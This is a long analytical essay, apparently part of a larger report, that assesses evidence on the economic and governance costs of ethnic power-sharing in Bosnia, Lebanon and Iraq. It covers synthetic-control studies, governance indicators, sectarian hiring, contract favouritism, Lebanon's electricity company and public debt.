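Kešeljević, Nikolić and Spruk studied 78 regions of Bosnia, Croatia, North Macedonia, Serbia and Slovenia from 1950 to 2015, and built a synthetic control for each one. On average, income per head fell 38 percent below the counterfactual. When they built the controls only from Greece, Italy, Portugal, Spain and Turkey, the loss rose to 46 percent. The loss appeared permanent in 89 percent of the regions. Costalli, Moretti and Pischedda had already applied synthetic control to civil wars in many countries in *The Economic Costs of Civil War* (2014). Kešeljević and colleagues judge the Yugoslav loss to be about a third larger than that of an average civil war.

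The event here is the violent breakup of Yugoslavia. Kešeljević and colleagues date its start to the late 1980s, when, in their view, the Yugoslav army became more violent, although large-scale fighting began in 1991. Their estimate therefore includes the effects of the late stages of Yugoslavia's debt crisis and the hyperinflation of 1989, as well as those of the wars.

The results for Serbia and North Macedonia weaken the case for blaming Bosnia's settlement. Regions in those two countries suffered the worst losses, though neither country had a constitution like Dayton's. North Macedonia also largely escaped the fighting of the 1990s and shared power only after 2001. If Dayton's vetoes were the main reason for poor growth in the region, Bosnia's losses should have stood out.

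Serbia and North Macedonia had many other reasons to lose income. Serbia went through international sanctions, another hyperinflation and the NATO bombing of 1999. North Macedonia lost its main market when Yugoslavia broke up, and Greece imposed a trade embargo on it. Bosnia received much reconstruction aid, which could have hidden some of the harm from its constitution. The comparison therefore weakens the case against Dayton but does not show that Dayton was harmless.

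All five republics also went through the end of socialism, which brought deep recessions across eastern Europe in the early 1990s. Hardly any of the donor countries did. Kešeljević and colleagues ran the test with a false, earlier date, which helps to rule out that the gap began with the economic troubles of the 1980s. However, this test cannot separate the effect of the war from that of a shock that arrived at the same time.

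Kešeljević and colleagues describe the donor pool as free of armed conflict, but their list of 32 countries (28 in the abstract) includes Colombia, which fought guerrillas for half a century, and Turkey, which has fought Kurdish insurgents since 1984. Their literature review cites research on what the Kurdish conflict cost the Turkish economy.

With Mediterranean donors, the synthetic version of Herzegovina-Neretva, the canton around Mostar, is 70 percent Ağrı and 20 percent Adıyaman, two poor provinces in eastern Turkey. Small shares of northern Italy, Calabria and north-eastern Greece make up the rest. Ağrı is largely Kurdish and lies in the part of Turkey that the Kurdish insurgency affected most. If the conflict held back Ağrı's economy, the counterfactual for the canton is too low and the true loss was larger than the estimate.

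Kešeljević and colleagues ran 12.5 billion placebo simulations, but the 78 regions in their study all lived through the same breakup. More simulations can establish that the region did badly, which few people doubt, but not whether war, sanctions, lost markets or constitutions were responsible.

Kešeljević and colleagues also looked at which regions lost most:

- Capital cities lost about half as much as other regions.
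- A 1 percent increase in displacement, which they measured by changes in population density, went with a further 2 percent loss of income. They attribute about a third of the total decline to displacement.
- Ethnic division and polarisation account for about 40 percent of the variation in losses.

The last finding is the most relevant to power-sharing. Kešeljević and colleagues suggest that groups in divided regions cooperated less after the war, and a constitution that rewards ethnic parties could plausibly reduce cooperation further. But divided regions also saw much of the worst fighting, which could explain the lower cooperation on its own.

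The 38 percent is an average for all five republics, not an estimate for Bosnia. For a Bosnian region, a researcher could try to separate the effects of Dayton from those of the war by looking at how the gap changed after 1995. Kešeljević and colleagues find some recovery after Dayton, but no return to the counterfactual.

To judge Dayton's part in that recovery, a researcher would still need to compare Bosnia with a similar place. Croatian regions just across the border would be a reasonable choice because they had similar incomes before 1991 and similar war damage. They had a different constitution after 1995, but also better prospects of joining the EU.

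### Where the $24,000 figure comes from

Makdisi and Marktanner, economists at the American University of Beirut, used a computer simulation instead of synthetic control. They first estimated how income, democracy, inequality, investment and manufactured exports affect one another, using five-year averages from countries around the world between 1961 and 2004. They then set Lebanon's 1970 income per head at $4,000 and simulated its growth to 2005 under different assumptions.

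| Simulation | Assumption | Income per head in 2005 (dollars of 2000) |
|---|---|---|
| War | Growth of 3 percent until 1975, −5 percent during the civil war, 7 percent afterwards | 5,263 |
| Base | No civil war, steady growth of 3 percent | 11,255 |
| Less regional oil | The region relies on oil exports no more than the world average; growth of 4.2 percent | 16,882 |
| Fewer refugees | The region has no more refugees per person than the world average; growth of 4.6 percent | 19,305 |
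| Both changes | Growth of 5.8 percent | 28,778 |

The headline loss of $23,515 is the difference between the highest figure, $28,778, and the lowest, $5,263. The absence of a civil war accounts for $5,992 of this, or about a quarter. The other $17,523 comes from assuming a different neighbourhood for Lebanon, with less oil and without the exceptional number of refugees from the Arab-Israeli conflict, which no Lebanese constitution could have brought about.

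The model has no variable for power-sharing, such as a measure of quotas, vetoes or coalition rules. The closest variable is an index of "outside intervention vulnerability", which Makdisi and Marktanner calculated from a country's mix of Muslims and Christians and from how democratic its neighbours are. Lebanon scores very high because its religious mix is so even, and it would have had the same score under a secular constitution.

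Makdisi and Marktanner's final calculation uses a single estimate of the effect of regional politics for all countries, whatever their religious mix. A fall of 12 percentage points in the region's oil exports as a share of GDP adds 1.2 percentage points to annual growth. Jordan, which has neither Lebanon's divisions nor its quotas, would gain the same 1.2 points.

The result is also implausibly large. An income of $28,778 would have made Lebanon about a third richer than western Europe, where the average in Makdisi and Marktanner's own data was $21,800 in the early 2000s. Steady growth of 5.8 percent per head for 35 years would be exceptional for any country. The simulation reaches that rate by assuming base growth of 3 percent and adding gains that do not shrink over time.

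Makdisi and Marktanner connect these estimates to power-sharing by arguing that sectarian government leaves Lebanon open to foreign meddling, because each community looks for a patron abroad, and that a secular democracy would be less exposed. In a later version, Makdisi and Marktanner (2009) argue that full democracy would further reduce the country's "conflict potential". This may be right, and Lebanon's history supports it, but the simulation does not test what a new constitution would do.

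Press coverage dropped these distinctions. The Daily Star (2008) reported that the sectarian system had cost Lebanon almost $24,000 a year per head, and also that each Lebanese would be making $23,515 instead of $4,000. This confuses the income lost with the income people would have had.

### Nine percent of GDP a year

The estimate most directly relevant to power-sharing appeared in the World Bank's 2015 report on Lebanon, which put the cost of "confessional governance" (government by religious community) at 9 percent of GDP a year. The Bank took the number from *The Costs of the Lebanese Sectarian System* (2014), an unpublished paper by Jad Chaaban of the American University of Beirut.

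The Bank's executive summary gives the total without a breakdown. The total could be a sum of wasteful spending, such as unnecessary jobs and inflated contracts, or a modelled shortfall, which compares actual GDP with an estimate of what it would otherwise have been.

Accounting totals are difficult to build, as the state electricity company shows. The Bank calls it the "poster child" of confessional waste. Government transfers to the company since 1992 came to 55 percent of 2013 GDP, or about 2.5 percent a year, more than a quarter of the 9 percent. But much of this money paid for power that homes and businesses used. Only the part lost to inefficiency or theft, together with the harm that power cuts did to businesses, was a cost to the country as a whole.

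If the 9 percent figure describes lost output as a share of actual output, Lebanon could have produced about $4.5 billion more in a year when it produced $50 billion. If it is a share of what Lebanon would have produced, output would have been about $55 billion ($50 billion ÷ 0.91). Either way, the loss is about $1,000 per person per year for a population of 4.5 million.

Rahbani (2015), in *GDP at half potential due to confessional governance*, reported a much larger loss and attributed it to the World Bank. According to the article, Lebanon's GDP would have been more than $100 billion instead of $50 billion without 25 years of confessional government. To double GDP over that period, growth would have had to be about 2.8 percentage points higher each year (1.028^25 ≈ 2). Lebanon's growth actually averaged 4.4 percent, so it would have needed more than 7 percent a year for 25 years, which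 very few countries have ever achieved.

A loss of 9 percent a year can grow over time if some of the lost money would have been invested. Investment was about 21 percent of GDP in 2000–04, according to Salti's data. If Lebanon had recovered the 9 percent and invested a fifth of it, at the same return as its other investment, GDP after 25 years would have been about 20 percent higher. If it had invested every recovered dollar, GDP would have been roughly 75 percent higher, still short of the doubling in the headline.

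The Bank also estimated the cost of conflict separately from that of confessional governance. It estimated that the 2006 war caused $2.8 billion in direct and $700 million in indirect damage, and that Syria's war had cost Lebanon $7.5 billion in lost output by the end of 2014. Yet the Bank describes confessional government and conflict as reinforcing each other. Some of the war damage is therefore due to confessional government if sectarian parties draw in foreign sponsors, and some of the 9 percent is due to the wars if they weakened the state.

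An average of ordinary years can also leave out a rare disaster. The 9 percent figure dates from before Lebanon's economy shrank by nearly 40 percent. If power-sharing helped cause that collapse, for example by letting parties block a banking reform that might have prevented it, its cost is several times the annual figure. If monetary policy was mainly to blame, 9 percent may be about right or even too high.

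### Iraq

None of these five estimates covers Iraq, where a synthetic control would be even harder to build. Between 1980 and 2003, Iraq fought Iran, invaded Kuwait, lost a war to an American-led coalition and spent more than a decade under United Nations sanctions. A mix of other countries might match its income over those years, but only by coincidence.

The event is just as difficult to isolate. Within a few months in 2003, the invasion toppled a dictatorship, the occupiers dissolved the army, the United Nations lifted most of its sanctions, and politicians began to share out offices by community. A gap that starts in 2003 would reflect all of these changes, along with the insurgency that followed and large swings in the oil price. Other oil exporters would make the best donors, but their output did not follow the same path as Iraq's, which was recovering from sanctions and war. Studying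 only the non-oil economy would reduce this problem but not remove it.

The effect of Iraq's delays in forming a cabinet would be easier to estimate, because the delays have clear dates and vary in length from one election to the next. A researcher could compare public investment, late payments to contractors and non-oil output during long and short delays, while allowing for the oil price. This would measure only one way that power-sharing might slow the economy, but unlike the larger estimates, it would start from a direct effect of the bargaining over posts.

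## Expert ratings: corruption and government effectiveness scores

Quotas and vetoes should damage a government before they damage an economy, so ratings of how well governments work are closer to the suspected cause than estimates of lost income are. The most widely used ratings, the World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators, cover more than 200 countries and territories from 1996 onwards. Lebanon's scores have fallen a long way, Iraq's are higher than they were under Saddam Hussein, and Bosnia's have slipped by an amount that could be noise.

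### How the World Bank builds a score

*The Worldwide Governance Indicators* (Jiang, Jain and colleagues, 2025) explains that the World Bank combines the opinions of others rather than inspecting governments itself. The Bank draws on 35 sources: 14 surveys of households or firms and 21 sets of expert ratings. It sorts more than 400 questions from these sources into six dimensions of governance, two of which bear most directly on power-sharing.

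The World Bank's control of corruption score covers bribery and the capture of the state by elites. Its questions include whether officials divert public funds, whether firms expect to give them gifts "to get things done", and how common cronyism is. The government effectiveness score covers public services, the civil service and policymaking, and is based on questions about roads, ports, primary schools, the quality of the bureaucracy and whether electricity supply holds businesses back.

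To combine the sources, the Bank puts every answer on a scale from 0 to 1 and averages each source's answers, so that each source counts once per dimension. It then estimates how much random error each source contains and gives the noisier ones less weight:

weight of a source = (1/σ²) ÷ (1 + the sum of 1/σ² over all sources)

Here σ is the typical size of a source's error. Suppose one source rates a country −1.2 with an error of 0.5, and another rates it −0.6 with an error of 1. Their values of 1/σ² are 4 and 1, so their weights are 4/6 and 1/6, and the estimate is −0.9. The remaining sixth goes to the world average, which is set at zero in this example. A country with few sources therefore gets a score closer to the average than its raters gave it.

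Scores usually fall between −2.5 and 2.5, and higher is better. Each has a standard error, which in the example is 1 ÷ √6, or about 0.41. The World Bank multiplies this by 1.64 to get a 90 percent range, here from about −1.6 to −0.2. Real scores are more precise. In the Bank's *Worldwide Governance Indicators* database, one badly governed country with eight or nine sources has standard errors of about 0.2 for corruption and 0.3 for effectiveness.

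Jiang and colleagues call a change significant only if the ranges for the two years do not overlap. With standard errors of that size, a corruption score would have to move by about 0.65 and an effectiveness score by about 1. This test is strict, since changes of about 0.45 and 0.7 would be enough if the errors in the two years were unrelated. Margins of error were wider in the early years because the Bank had only 11 sources in 1996.

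The Bank changed its method in December 2025. *The Worldwide Governance Indicators* (Kaufmann and Kraay, 2024) describes the original version, which fixed the world average at zero every year, so a country's score could fall simply because others improved. The new version lets the average move and adds a scale from 0 to 100, whose end points represent imaginary countries with the worst and best possible answers from every global source. The Bank also replaced three sources, dropped 27 political questions and recalculated every score back to 1996. Comparing an old-method score for one year with a new-method score for another would mix real changes in governance with the effects of the revision. The Peninsula's *Qatar ranks first regionally in key 2026 Worldwide Governance Indicators* (2026) reports on a further update in October 2026.

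### Two other indexes

Transparency International, an anti-corruption group based in Berlin, publishes a yearly index that covers only corruption. The *Corruption Perceptions Index 2025* scores 182 countries from 0 (highly corrupt) to 100 (very clean), with a global average of 42. It combines 13 sources from 12 institutions, using only ratings by country experts or business people, not ordinary citizens. According to Transparency International's *Technical Note on the Methodology* (2025), from 2025 the index uses the World Economic Forum's final country figures from its survey of executives, instead of calculating its own from individual answers.

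Lebanon scored 24 on Transparency International's Corruption Perceptions Index in 2023 and 22 in 2024. After the 2024 drop, L'Orient Today's *Lebanon loses two points in the Corruption Perception Index* described the country as sinking further into corruption. The score rose to 23 in 2025, which put Lebanon 153rd of 182. Changes of a point or two are probably too small to be newsworthy.

The Bertelsmann Transformation Index (BTI), from the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, covers 137 countries every two years. A country expert scores each country against a detailed codebook and writes a report, which a second expert reviews. The foundation then adjusts the scores within and between regions to make them comparable. The reports are public, so readers can see the reasoning behind each score.

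These indexes overlap. The BTI is one of the World Bank's 35 sources, and the World Economic Forum's survey is used in both the Bank's corruption score and Transparency International's. If all three indexes rate Lebanon poorly, those ratings partly reflect the same opinions.

### The record since 1996

The figures below follow the World Bank's original method, which runs to 2023. Bosnia's come from DBnomics' copy of the Bank's series, *Annual – Control of Corruption*. DBnomics has the same series for Albania, a neighbour without ethnic power-sharing. Most of the Lebanese and Iraqi figures come from copies on the statistics site HistorySaid, including *Lebanon Control of Corruption*, *Lebanon Average Government Effectiveness 1996-2025* and *Iraq Lowest Government Effectiveness*. Iraq's first and last corruption scores are from CEIC's *Iraq Country Governance Indicators*. Bosnia's last figure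 is a four-year average calculated from the mean of the whole series.

| Country and score | Early | 2010 | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bosnia, corruption | −0.27 (1996) | −0.34 | −0.66 (2019–22) |
| Albania, corruption | −0.89 (1996) | −0.53 | −0.41 (2022) |
| Lebanon, corruption | −0.66 (1996) | −0.92 | −1.23 (2023) |
| Iraq, corruption | −1.60 (1996) | −1.36 | −1.37 (2017) |
| Lebanon, effectiveness | 0.03 (2000) | −0.14 | −1.58 (2023) |
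| Iraq, effectiveness | −2.09 (1996) | −1.10 | −1.39 (2023) |

Only two changes in the table pass the strict test. Lebanon's effectiveness score fell by 1.44 between 2010 and 2023, and Iraq's rose by 0.99 between 1996 and 2010. Iraq's rise is right on the threshold and would probably miss it with the wider margins of 1996. Lebanon's 0.57 fall in corruption scores since 1996 and Albania's 0.49 improvement pass only the looser test.

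### Do frozen systems decay?

Lebanon is the best evidence for the common assumption that a frozen settlement makes government steadily worse. It ranked 100th in the world for government effectiveness in 2010 and 191st in 2023. A little under half of the fall had happened by 2019, the year the banking system failed, and the largest single-year drop in its score (0.40) came in 2020.

Such falls are rare. Jiang and colleagues found a significant decline in government effectiveness between 2004 and 2024 in only about 0.5 percent of economies, or roughly one country. The revised method may also make Lebanon's fall look smaller. According to the Lebanese bank Credit Libanais, none of the country's six scores for 2024 was below −1.39, whereas the old method put government effectiveness at −1.58 for 2023.

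Lebanon's corruption score did not decline steadily either. It fell from −0.53 in 2005 to −1.00 in 2006, according to HistorySaid's *Lebanon Control of Corruption 2000s*, and then by only another 0.23 over the next 17 years, even though the banks collapsed in that period. The sharp drop followed the assassination of Rafic Hariri and the departure of Syrian troops in 2005, and coincided with the 2006 war with Israel. None of these events would have made officials take twice as many bribes within a year. Raters may have become more pessimistic about the country in general, or learned more about old corruption after the Syrians left.

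The mix of sources also changed in 2006, when the indicators added Gallup's World Poll, which asks people whether corruption is widespread in their government. If Lebanese respondents were harsher than the experts, relative to people elsewhere, adding the poll would have lowered Lebanon's score without any change in corruption. The World Bank cites a similar problem to explain why the series starts in 1996. Extending it further back would mean losing sources, which could move scores without any real change in governance.

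U4, a Norwegian centre that advises aid agencies on corruption, describes the fall in Lebanon's score from −0.92 in 2013 to −1.23 in 2023 as a significant deterioration. The fall of 0.31 is about half the size needed to pass the overlap test.

Iraq does not fit the theory of decay. Its effectiveness score rose from −1.96 in 2002, the year before party leaders began to share out posts by community, to −1.19 in 2009, according to HistorySaid's *Iraq Government Effectiveness 2000s*. The biggest gain, of 0.33, came in 2008, as sectarian killing subsided and oil prices reached a record. The score peaked at −1.05 in 2013 and fell to −1.31 by 2019, according to HistorySaid's *Iraq Government Effectiveness 2010s*. Islamic State seized Mosul and the oil price fell in 2014, but the score barely moved until 2015. That delay may be an artefact, because the World Bank reuses a source's last rating until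 a new one appears.

Iraq's score is still among the world's worst, even though almost any government might have improved on the sanctions and dictatorship it started from. The Millennium Challenge Corporation, an American aid agency that uses the World Bank's scores, put Iraq at the 3rd percentile of its comparison group for government effectiveness and the 6th for corruption.

Oil states without sectarian quotas can score as badly as Iraq. In the World Bank's ranking for 2010, Iraq had a corruption score of −1.36, compared with −1.33 for Angola and −1.26 for Libya, then under Muammar Gaddafi. These differences are too small to be meaningful, which is a reason to suspect that oil money in the hands of politicians does much of the harm that people blame on *muhasasa*.

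Iraq's latest reported gain shows how easily people read too much into these scores. The University of Kerbala's *Iraq Achieves the Second-Highest Rate of Improvement Globally* (2026) presents a rise from 29.5 to 32.5 on the new scale between 2023 and 2024 as an achievement, but the typical margin of error for a country rated as poorly as Iraq is six to eight points in each direction.

Bosnia's corruption score hardly changed between 1996 (−0.27) and 2014 (−0.30), apart from a temporary dip around 2000. It then fell every year to −0.61 in 2018 and reached a low of −0.68 between 2019 and 2022. That low was 0.44 below the 2013 score of −0.24, a drop slightly too small to meet even the looser test.

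Dayton's rules were the same in 2013 as in 2018, so they cannot by themselves explain why the decline began when it did. Patronage may have built up slowly as parties filled one institution after another, but that should also have caused some decline in the first eighteen years.

Bosnia looks worse compared with Albania than compared with its own past scores. In 1996 Bosnia was 0.62 points ahead. The two countries were level in 2016, and Bosnia's average for 2019–22 was about 0.25 below Albania's 2022 score. That swing of 0.87 is probably larger than chance would produce, though wide margins of error in 1996 leave some doubt. Albania improved while Bosnia did not, which is more consistent with a freeze preventing reform than with it causing decay. But Albania did not have to recover from a war, and it began with one of the lowest scores in Europe, so it had more room to rise.

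Lebanon's record is also consistent with a narrower version of the theory, that frozen systems cope badly with shocks. According to the BTI's 2026 report on Lebanon, parliament repeatedly failed to elect a president between 2022 and 2024 because Hezbollah and its allies insisted on a candidate without a majority. Meanwhile, a caretaker government ran the country with less accountability than a regular one. But Lebanon's effectiveness score fell more slowly in those years than in 2020, and in 2024 effectiveness was the only one of the six dimensions on which Lebanon improved. Three countries are too few to settle the matter, so researchers also run regressions on these scores across many countries.

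### Objections to the scores

All of these scores measure perceptions, which may follow the news or the state of the economy. Jiang and colleagues accept that ideology, expectations and recent events can influence ratings, but they note that corruption rarely leaves a paper trail, so there may be nothing better to measure. Perceptions also have effects of their own, because a firm that expects officials to demand bribes may not invest.

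In the Bank's checks, Jiang and colleagues recalculated the scores 35 times, leaving out one source each time, and the results correlated with the originals at 0.96 or higher. Giving every source equal weight also made little difference. But if most raters share a mistaken belief about Lebanon, removing one of them will not expose it. Shared beliefs would also make the published margins of error too narrow, since the formula treats each source's errors as independent.

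Raters may share a belief that sectarian government is corrupt. U4 cites the BTI's 2024 report on Lebanon, which lists sectarian loyalties among the personal connections that have reportedly become more important since 2019. An expert who already blames the sectarian system for corruption might give a country a lower score because it has sectarian quotas. Using that score to show that power-sharing causes corruption would be circular.

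Lebanon's early scores are good evidence that raters do not automatically mark down power-sharing systems. In 2000 they placed its government effectiveness at 0.03, about the world average, although they all knew its offices were already divided by sect. Iraq's scores rose after it adopted quotas. The BTI's 2026 report on Iraq also credits the previous government with holding together and avoiding the deadlocks of earlier years, which would be surprising if raters had this bias. They could still have a subtler bias if they began to blame sectarianism only after things went wrong.

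Researchers could test whether experts' views on power-sharing affect their ratings by comparing those ratings with survey answers from firms and households. An expert who rates the quality of the bureaucracy may well have a theory of consociation in mind, whereas a manager can report power cuts without one. If experts' scores for Lebanon fell after 2005 but the survey answers did not worsen, the fall would look like a change of opinion among experts. If both worsened, the decline would be harder to dismiss.

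A single national score also hides differences within a country. Bosnia's two Entities run most of the government that citizens deal with, and Iraq's Kurdistan Region has its own administration. The European Quality of Government Index, produced at the University of Gothenburg, surveys citizens region by region, so regional scores are feasible. A similar survey in Bosnia could compare districts that went through the same war and have the same national constitution but differ in how much their local rules let parties block one another.

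The Bank replies that it never meant the scores for this purpose. Jiang and colleagues describe them as an early signal of where to look more closely and write that they "are not designed to evaluate the impacts of specific reforms within individual countries".

Defenders of power-sharing can also object that it promises each group a voice, which scores for corruption and effectiveness do not measure. Lebanon's best score in 2024, according to Credit Libanais, was −0.77 for voice and accountability, which covers elections, the media and citizens' ability to hold governments to account. The highest in the region was Tunisia's, at −0.68. Lebanon's politics thus remained among the more open in the Arab world while its government was failing. The scores do not show that power-sharing protects freedom, however, because Tunisia scored slightly higher without sectarian quotas.

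## Payrolls, budgets, laws and company records: how the state is weakened

A fall in a governance score may not show which office failed or why. Payrolls, contracts, tax files and parliamentary records give more direct evidence, and critics of power-sharing expect them to show two mechanisms that weaken the state.

Patronage is one way frozen power-sharing weakens the state. Party ministers hire their supporters, and the payroll grows. Sacking people is much harder than postponing a power station, so governments cut investment instead, and people who can afford it buy electricity, water and schooling privately.

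The other way parties weaken the state is by delay. A party withholds its consent to a budget, a law or an appointment until it gets something else, often on an unrelated matter. Meanwhile, last year's arrangements continue.

Countries without quotas or group vetoes also have large payrolls and late budgets. These problems therefore count against power-sharing only if the record also shows that jobs were allocated by group or that one party's refusal delayed the decision. Lebanon has the best records of this kind.

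### Hiring by sect in Lebanon

Lebanon's constitution requires an equal split between Christians and Muslims only in the top civil service posts, but politicians apply the rule much further down. TRENDS Research's *Rule by Identity* (2022) reports that 106 people passed the examinations to become forest guards in 2016. Only 17 were Christian, and Gebran Bassil, then foreign minister and head of a large Christian party, stopped all 106 from taking up their posts.

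The opposite happened in the police. In 2010 the cabinet decided to recruit 10,000 people, but only 35 percent of the applicants were Christian. The government held another round, which took in 3,000 more Christians and 1,000 more Muslims, and in 2011 it accepted about 2,000 more Christians without a written examination. The quota enlarged the intake by up to 60 percent and lowered the standard for entry.

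Lebanon's national payroll fits the patronage story less well. The World Bank judged the public wage bill "not excessive" as a share of GDP compared with countries such as Turkey, Uruguay and Romania, although pensions were generous. It also reported that 70 percent of civil service posts were vacant, as were 41 percent of leading positions. A quota can add staff where leaders want jobs to hand out and leave posts empty where they cannot agree on whom to appoint. But a government that spends a third of its budget on interest also has a financial reason to leave posts unfilled.

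### Public money by sect and by need

The economists Nisreen Salti and Jad Chaaban compared Lebanese government spending between 1994 and 2004 with poverty, schooling and health in each region. CNAS's *Big Idea of the Day* (2010), a post from an American think tank, quotes their conclusion that each sect's share of spending closely matched its share of the population, "regardless of need or economic logic". The post describes this as an improvement on 1974, when southern Lebanon had 20 percent of the population and received 0.7 percent of the budget.

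The match is weaker evidence of a quota than it looks. Salti and Chaaban divided each district's spending among sects in proportion to their shares of its registered voters, so a government that spent the same amount on every citizen would produce a perfect match even without a quota.

TRENDS Research, citing a study, reports that Beirut received 16 percent of Lebanon's public investment, while the much poorer governorate of Nabatieh received 1 percent. Beirut had about twice as many residents, so it received roughly eight times as much per person. Nabatieh is mainly Shiite, which means spending can be balanced between the sects overall while a poor Shiite region gets very little.

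In *The Political Economy of Attracting Public Funds*, Salti and Chaaban (2010) added up what 80 of Lebanon's poorest villages and urban quarters each received from three development programmes, financed mainly by the World Bank, the American aid agency USAID and a Lebanese social fund. The neediest places were less likely to get money, with only 24 of the 54 poorest receiving any, compared with 16 of the other 26.

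Places with a mix of sects did better. Salti and Chaaban measured the mix partly with a fractionalisation index:

F = 1 − (n₁² + n₂² + … + nₖ²)

Here n₁ to nₖ are the sects' shares of the population, and F is the chance that two residents picked at random belong to different sects. They also used a related index of polarisation, which is highest when two groups are equal in size. A rise of two percentage points in polarisation was associated with about $92 more per resident, a large increase given that the average place received $150.

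Salti and Chaaban interpret this as sectarian balancing, since a mixed village lets several parties claim credit for one project. That is plausible, but the average F was only 7.6 percent, about what a village would have if 96 percent of its people belonged to one sect and 4 percent to another. The result therefore depends on a few mixed places. It also disappears when Salti and Chaaban stop comparing places within the same district. Foreign donors paid for much of the work, and they may prefer mixed villages for their own reasons.

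### Contracts and connected companies

Lebanon's Council for Development and Reconstruction (CDR) awards the contracts for most of the country's large public works. The government founded it in 1977, early in the civil war, and exempted it from civil service hiring rules and advance audits so that it could rebuild quickly. Relatives and allies of rival party leaders later filled its board, among them a brother of the speaker of parliament. The voting rules were written for a larger board than the five members who served, so every contract needed all five votes and each member had a veto.

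Ten companies took 60 percent of the council's contract spending between 2008 and 2017, according to Leenders. Companies with ties to the politicians behind the board made up 23 percent of those that won contracts between 2008 and early 2018, but they took 63.5 percent of the money. Companies with ties only to other politicians took about 15 percent, in line with their share of the winning companies. After allowing for company size, sector, region and source of funds, contracts won by companies tied to the politicians behind the board were still about 79 percent larger than those won by unconnected companies.

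The contrast between the two groups of connected firms is good evidence that a seat on the board was valuable. It does not prove overcharging, because a larger contract may reflect a larger job, and the council does not publish losing bids. Western lenders insist on opening the bidding to firms outside the council's approved lists, which should have reduced any favouritism. On the 76 contracts they financed, firms connected to the board had an advantage of about 68 percent, compared with 76 percent on Arab-financed contracts and 97 percent on domestic ones. The Western estimate is too imprecise to rule out either no advantage or one as large as the others, so these contracts do not show whether open bidding works.

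Diwan and Haidar (2020), in *Political Connections Reduce Job Creation*, listed Lebanon's politicians since 1992, their close relatives, their known friends and party members. They searched the commercial register for these names among the owners and managers of companies with at least 50 workers. They then found the same companies in anonymous tax records for 2005 to 2010 by matching founding dates and lines of business, which gave them 497 politically connected firms.

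Politically connected firms hired faster than comparable unconnected firms and paid about 22 percent more, yet produced about 27 percent less per worker. Diwan and Haidar attribute this to firms repaying political favours by employing a politician's voters. In 2009, an election year, connected firms added 14,500 jobs, about twice their average in the other years, without a matching rise in output.

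Unconnected competitors did worse, and each additional connected firm in a sector was associated with 9.4 percent less net job creation across that sector. Diwan and Haidar accept that they cannot firmly establish cause, because well-connected people may go into sheltered businesses such as quarrying, construction and medicine imports, which would grow slowly anyway. The evidence on election hiring is harder to dismiss, but it comes from one election.

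These findings concern political connections, which also exist in countries without sectarian quotas. Connected firms operated in 29 of Lebanon's 289 detailed sectors. Diwan and Haidar cite research that found them in 174 of 350 sectors in Egypt under authoritarian rule. They suggest that Lebanon's weak state had fewer favours to give than Egypt's. If they are right, power-sharing may have shaped who received favours in Lebanon while also limiting how many the state could give.

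### The electricity company

Lebanon's state electricity company, Electricité du Liban (EdL), cost the treasury an average of 2.3 percent of GDP a year between 1992 and 2013, and 4.4 percent a year from 2006. The government ran deficits throughout, so it borrowed the money. The World Bank put the total, including interest, at 55 percent of 2013 GDP, and estimated that without these losses the public debt would have been 88 percent of GDP instead of 143 percent.

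Lebanon's state electricity company could generate 2,019 megawatts when peak demand was 3,195, so it rationed power through rolling cuts. Beirut lost power for about three hours a day and poor regions for 12 or 13. Most households also paid for power from private generators, at about three times the state price, and the generator owners took in about $1.7 billion a year, or 4 percent of GDP. In this last step of the patronage mechanism, citizens pay twice for a public service.

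The World Bank blames sectarian politics, and one episode supports this view well. In the early 1990s planners chose seven sites for power stations because, according to a study the Bank cites, each community insisted on one. The government then built two that were hard to justify, at Tyre and Baalbek. The Bank also says that sectarian leaders protected workers and contractors within the company.

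Most of the losses come from electricity prices that the government froze in 1996 at a level that assumed oil at $23 a barrel. It kept them there when oil rose to $100 and raised them only in late 2022, after the economy had collapsed. Theft and unpaid bills were already a serious problem in 1981, during the civil war and eight years before Taif. Only about 54 percent of the electricity reached a paying customer that year. Politicians in many countries hold down energy prices because voters like cheap power, and none of Lebanon's communities had to use a veto to keep a popular subsidy.

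Surveys suggest that voters were not the only obstacle to reform. In one World Bank survey, more than half of households said they would pay double for a 24-hour supply. A reform that offered reliable power in exchange for higher prices might have been popular, but customers had little reason to trust a government that had promised repairs for three decades. Power-sharing may have made such promises less credible, because any large party could later block the work, although the financial records cannot show whether it had this effect.

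### Debt and the dollar peg

LCPS, the Lebanese Center for Policy Studies in Beirut, gives a breakdown of the $216 billion that Lebanon's government spent between 1993 and 2017:

| Item | Billions of dollars | Share of spending (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Debt service | 77 | 36 |
| Salaries and wages | 46 | 21 |
| Electricity company | 20 | 9 |
| Pensions | 19 | 9 |

Debt service was Lebanon's largest budget item by far, and it depended heavily on exchange-rate policy. Lebanon fixed its pound to the dollar in 1997. Banks paid high interest on foreign deposits, lent the money to the government at even higher rates, and kept the difference.

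High interest rates can make debt grow faster than GDP even when a government balances its budget before interest. Suppose debt is 150 percent of GDP, the interest rate is 8 percent, and GDP in current prices grows by 4 percent. After a year the debt is 162 and GDP is 104, so the ratio has risen to about 156 percent. Lebanon was in a similar position for about a decade up to the early 2010s. Excluding interest, its government took in more than it spent, yet it kept running large deficits. Interest explains those deficits better than patronage does.

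The World Bank's electricity total also depends on these rates, because much of it is interest. The $20 billion for electricity and the $77 billion for debt service partly share a cause, because some of the debt service was on money the government had borrowed to keep the electricity company going.

Lebanon's dollar peg is hard to separate entirely from politics. Leenders points out that leading politicians owned or controlled private banks, which profited from high-yield government debt, and sees such payouts as part of how power-sharing worked. However, Jordan has also pegged its currency to the dollar since the 1990s and did not end up with insolvent banks. Lebanon's trouble came from combining a peg with very large debts.

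As interest, wages and electricity absorbed the budget, less remained for investment. Leenders puts investment at under 5 percent of state spending in the 2000s and 2010s and at 3 percent in 2020, which fits his argument that the parties kept dividing resources until little was left.

### Budgets and laws that did not pass

After 2005, Lebanon's parliament did not approve another budget until 2017. Ministries could spend one-twelfth of the 2005 budget each month, and special laws and treasury advances covered the rest. One cause was a dispute in which members of the Hezbollah-led bloc demanded a review of money that earlier governments had spent outside the budget. Rules like the one-twelfth limit favour existing spending, since salaries continue while new projects wait.

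The World Bank partly blames the missing budgets for low public investment, which averaged about 1.5 percent of GDP. But investment had been that low since about 2000, several years before the budgets stopped. A shortage of money must therefore have contributed from the start, and the deadlock added to the problem.

Lebanon's parliament passed 352 laws between 2009 and 2017, and the Lebanese Center for Policy Studies (LCPS) judged that 31 of them, or 9 percent, addressed people's worries. Clingendael, a Dutch research institute, uses this figure to argue that power-sharing neglects public needs. It adds that 58 percent of citizens named social and economic problems as their main concern, compared with 30 percent of members of parliament.

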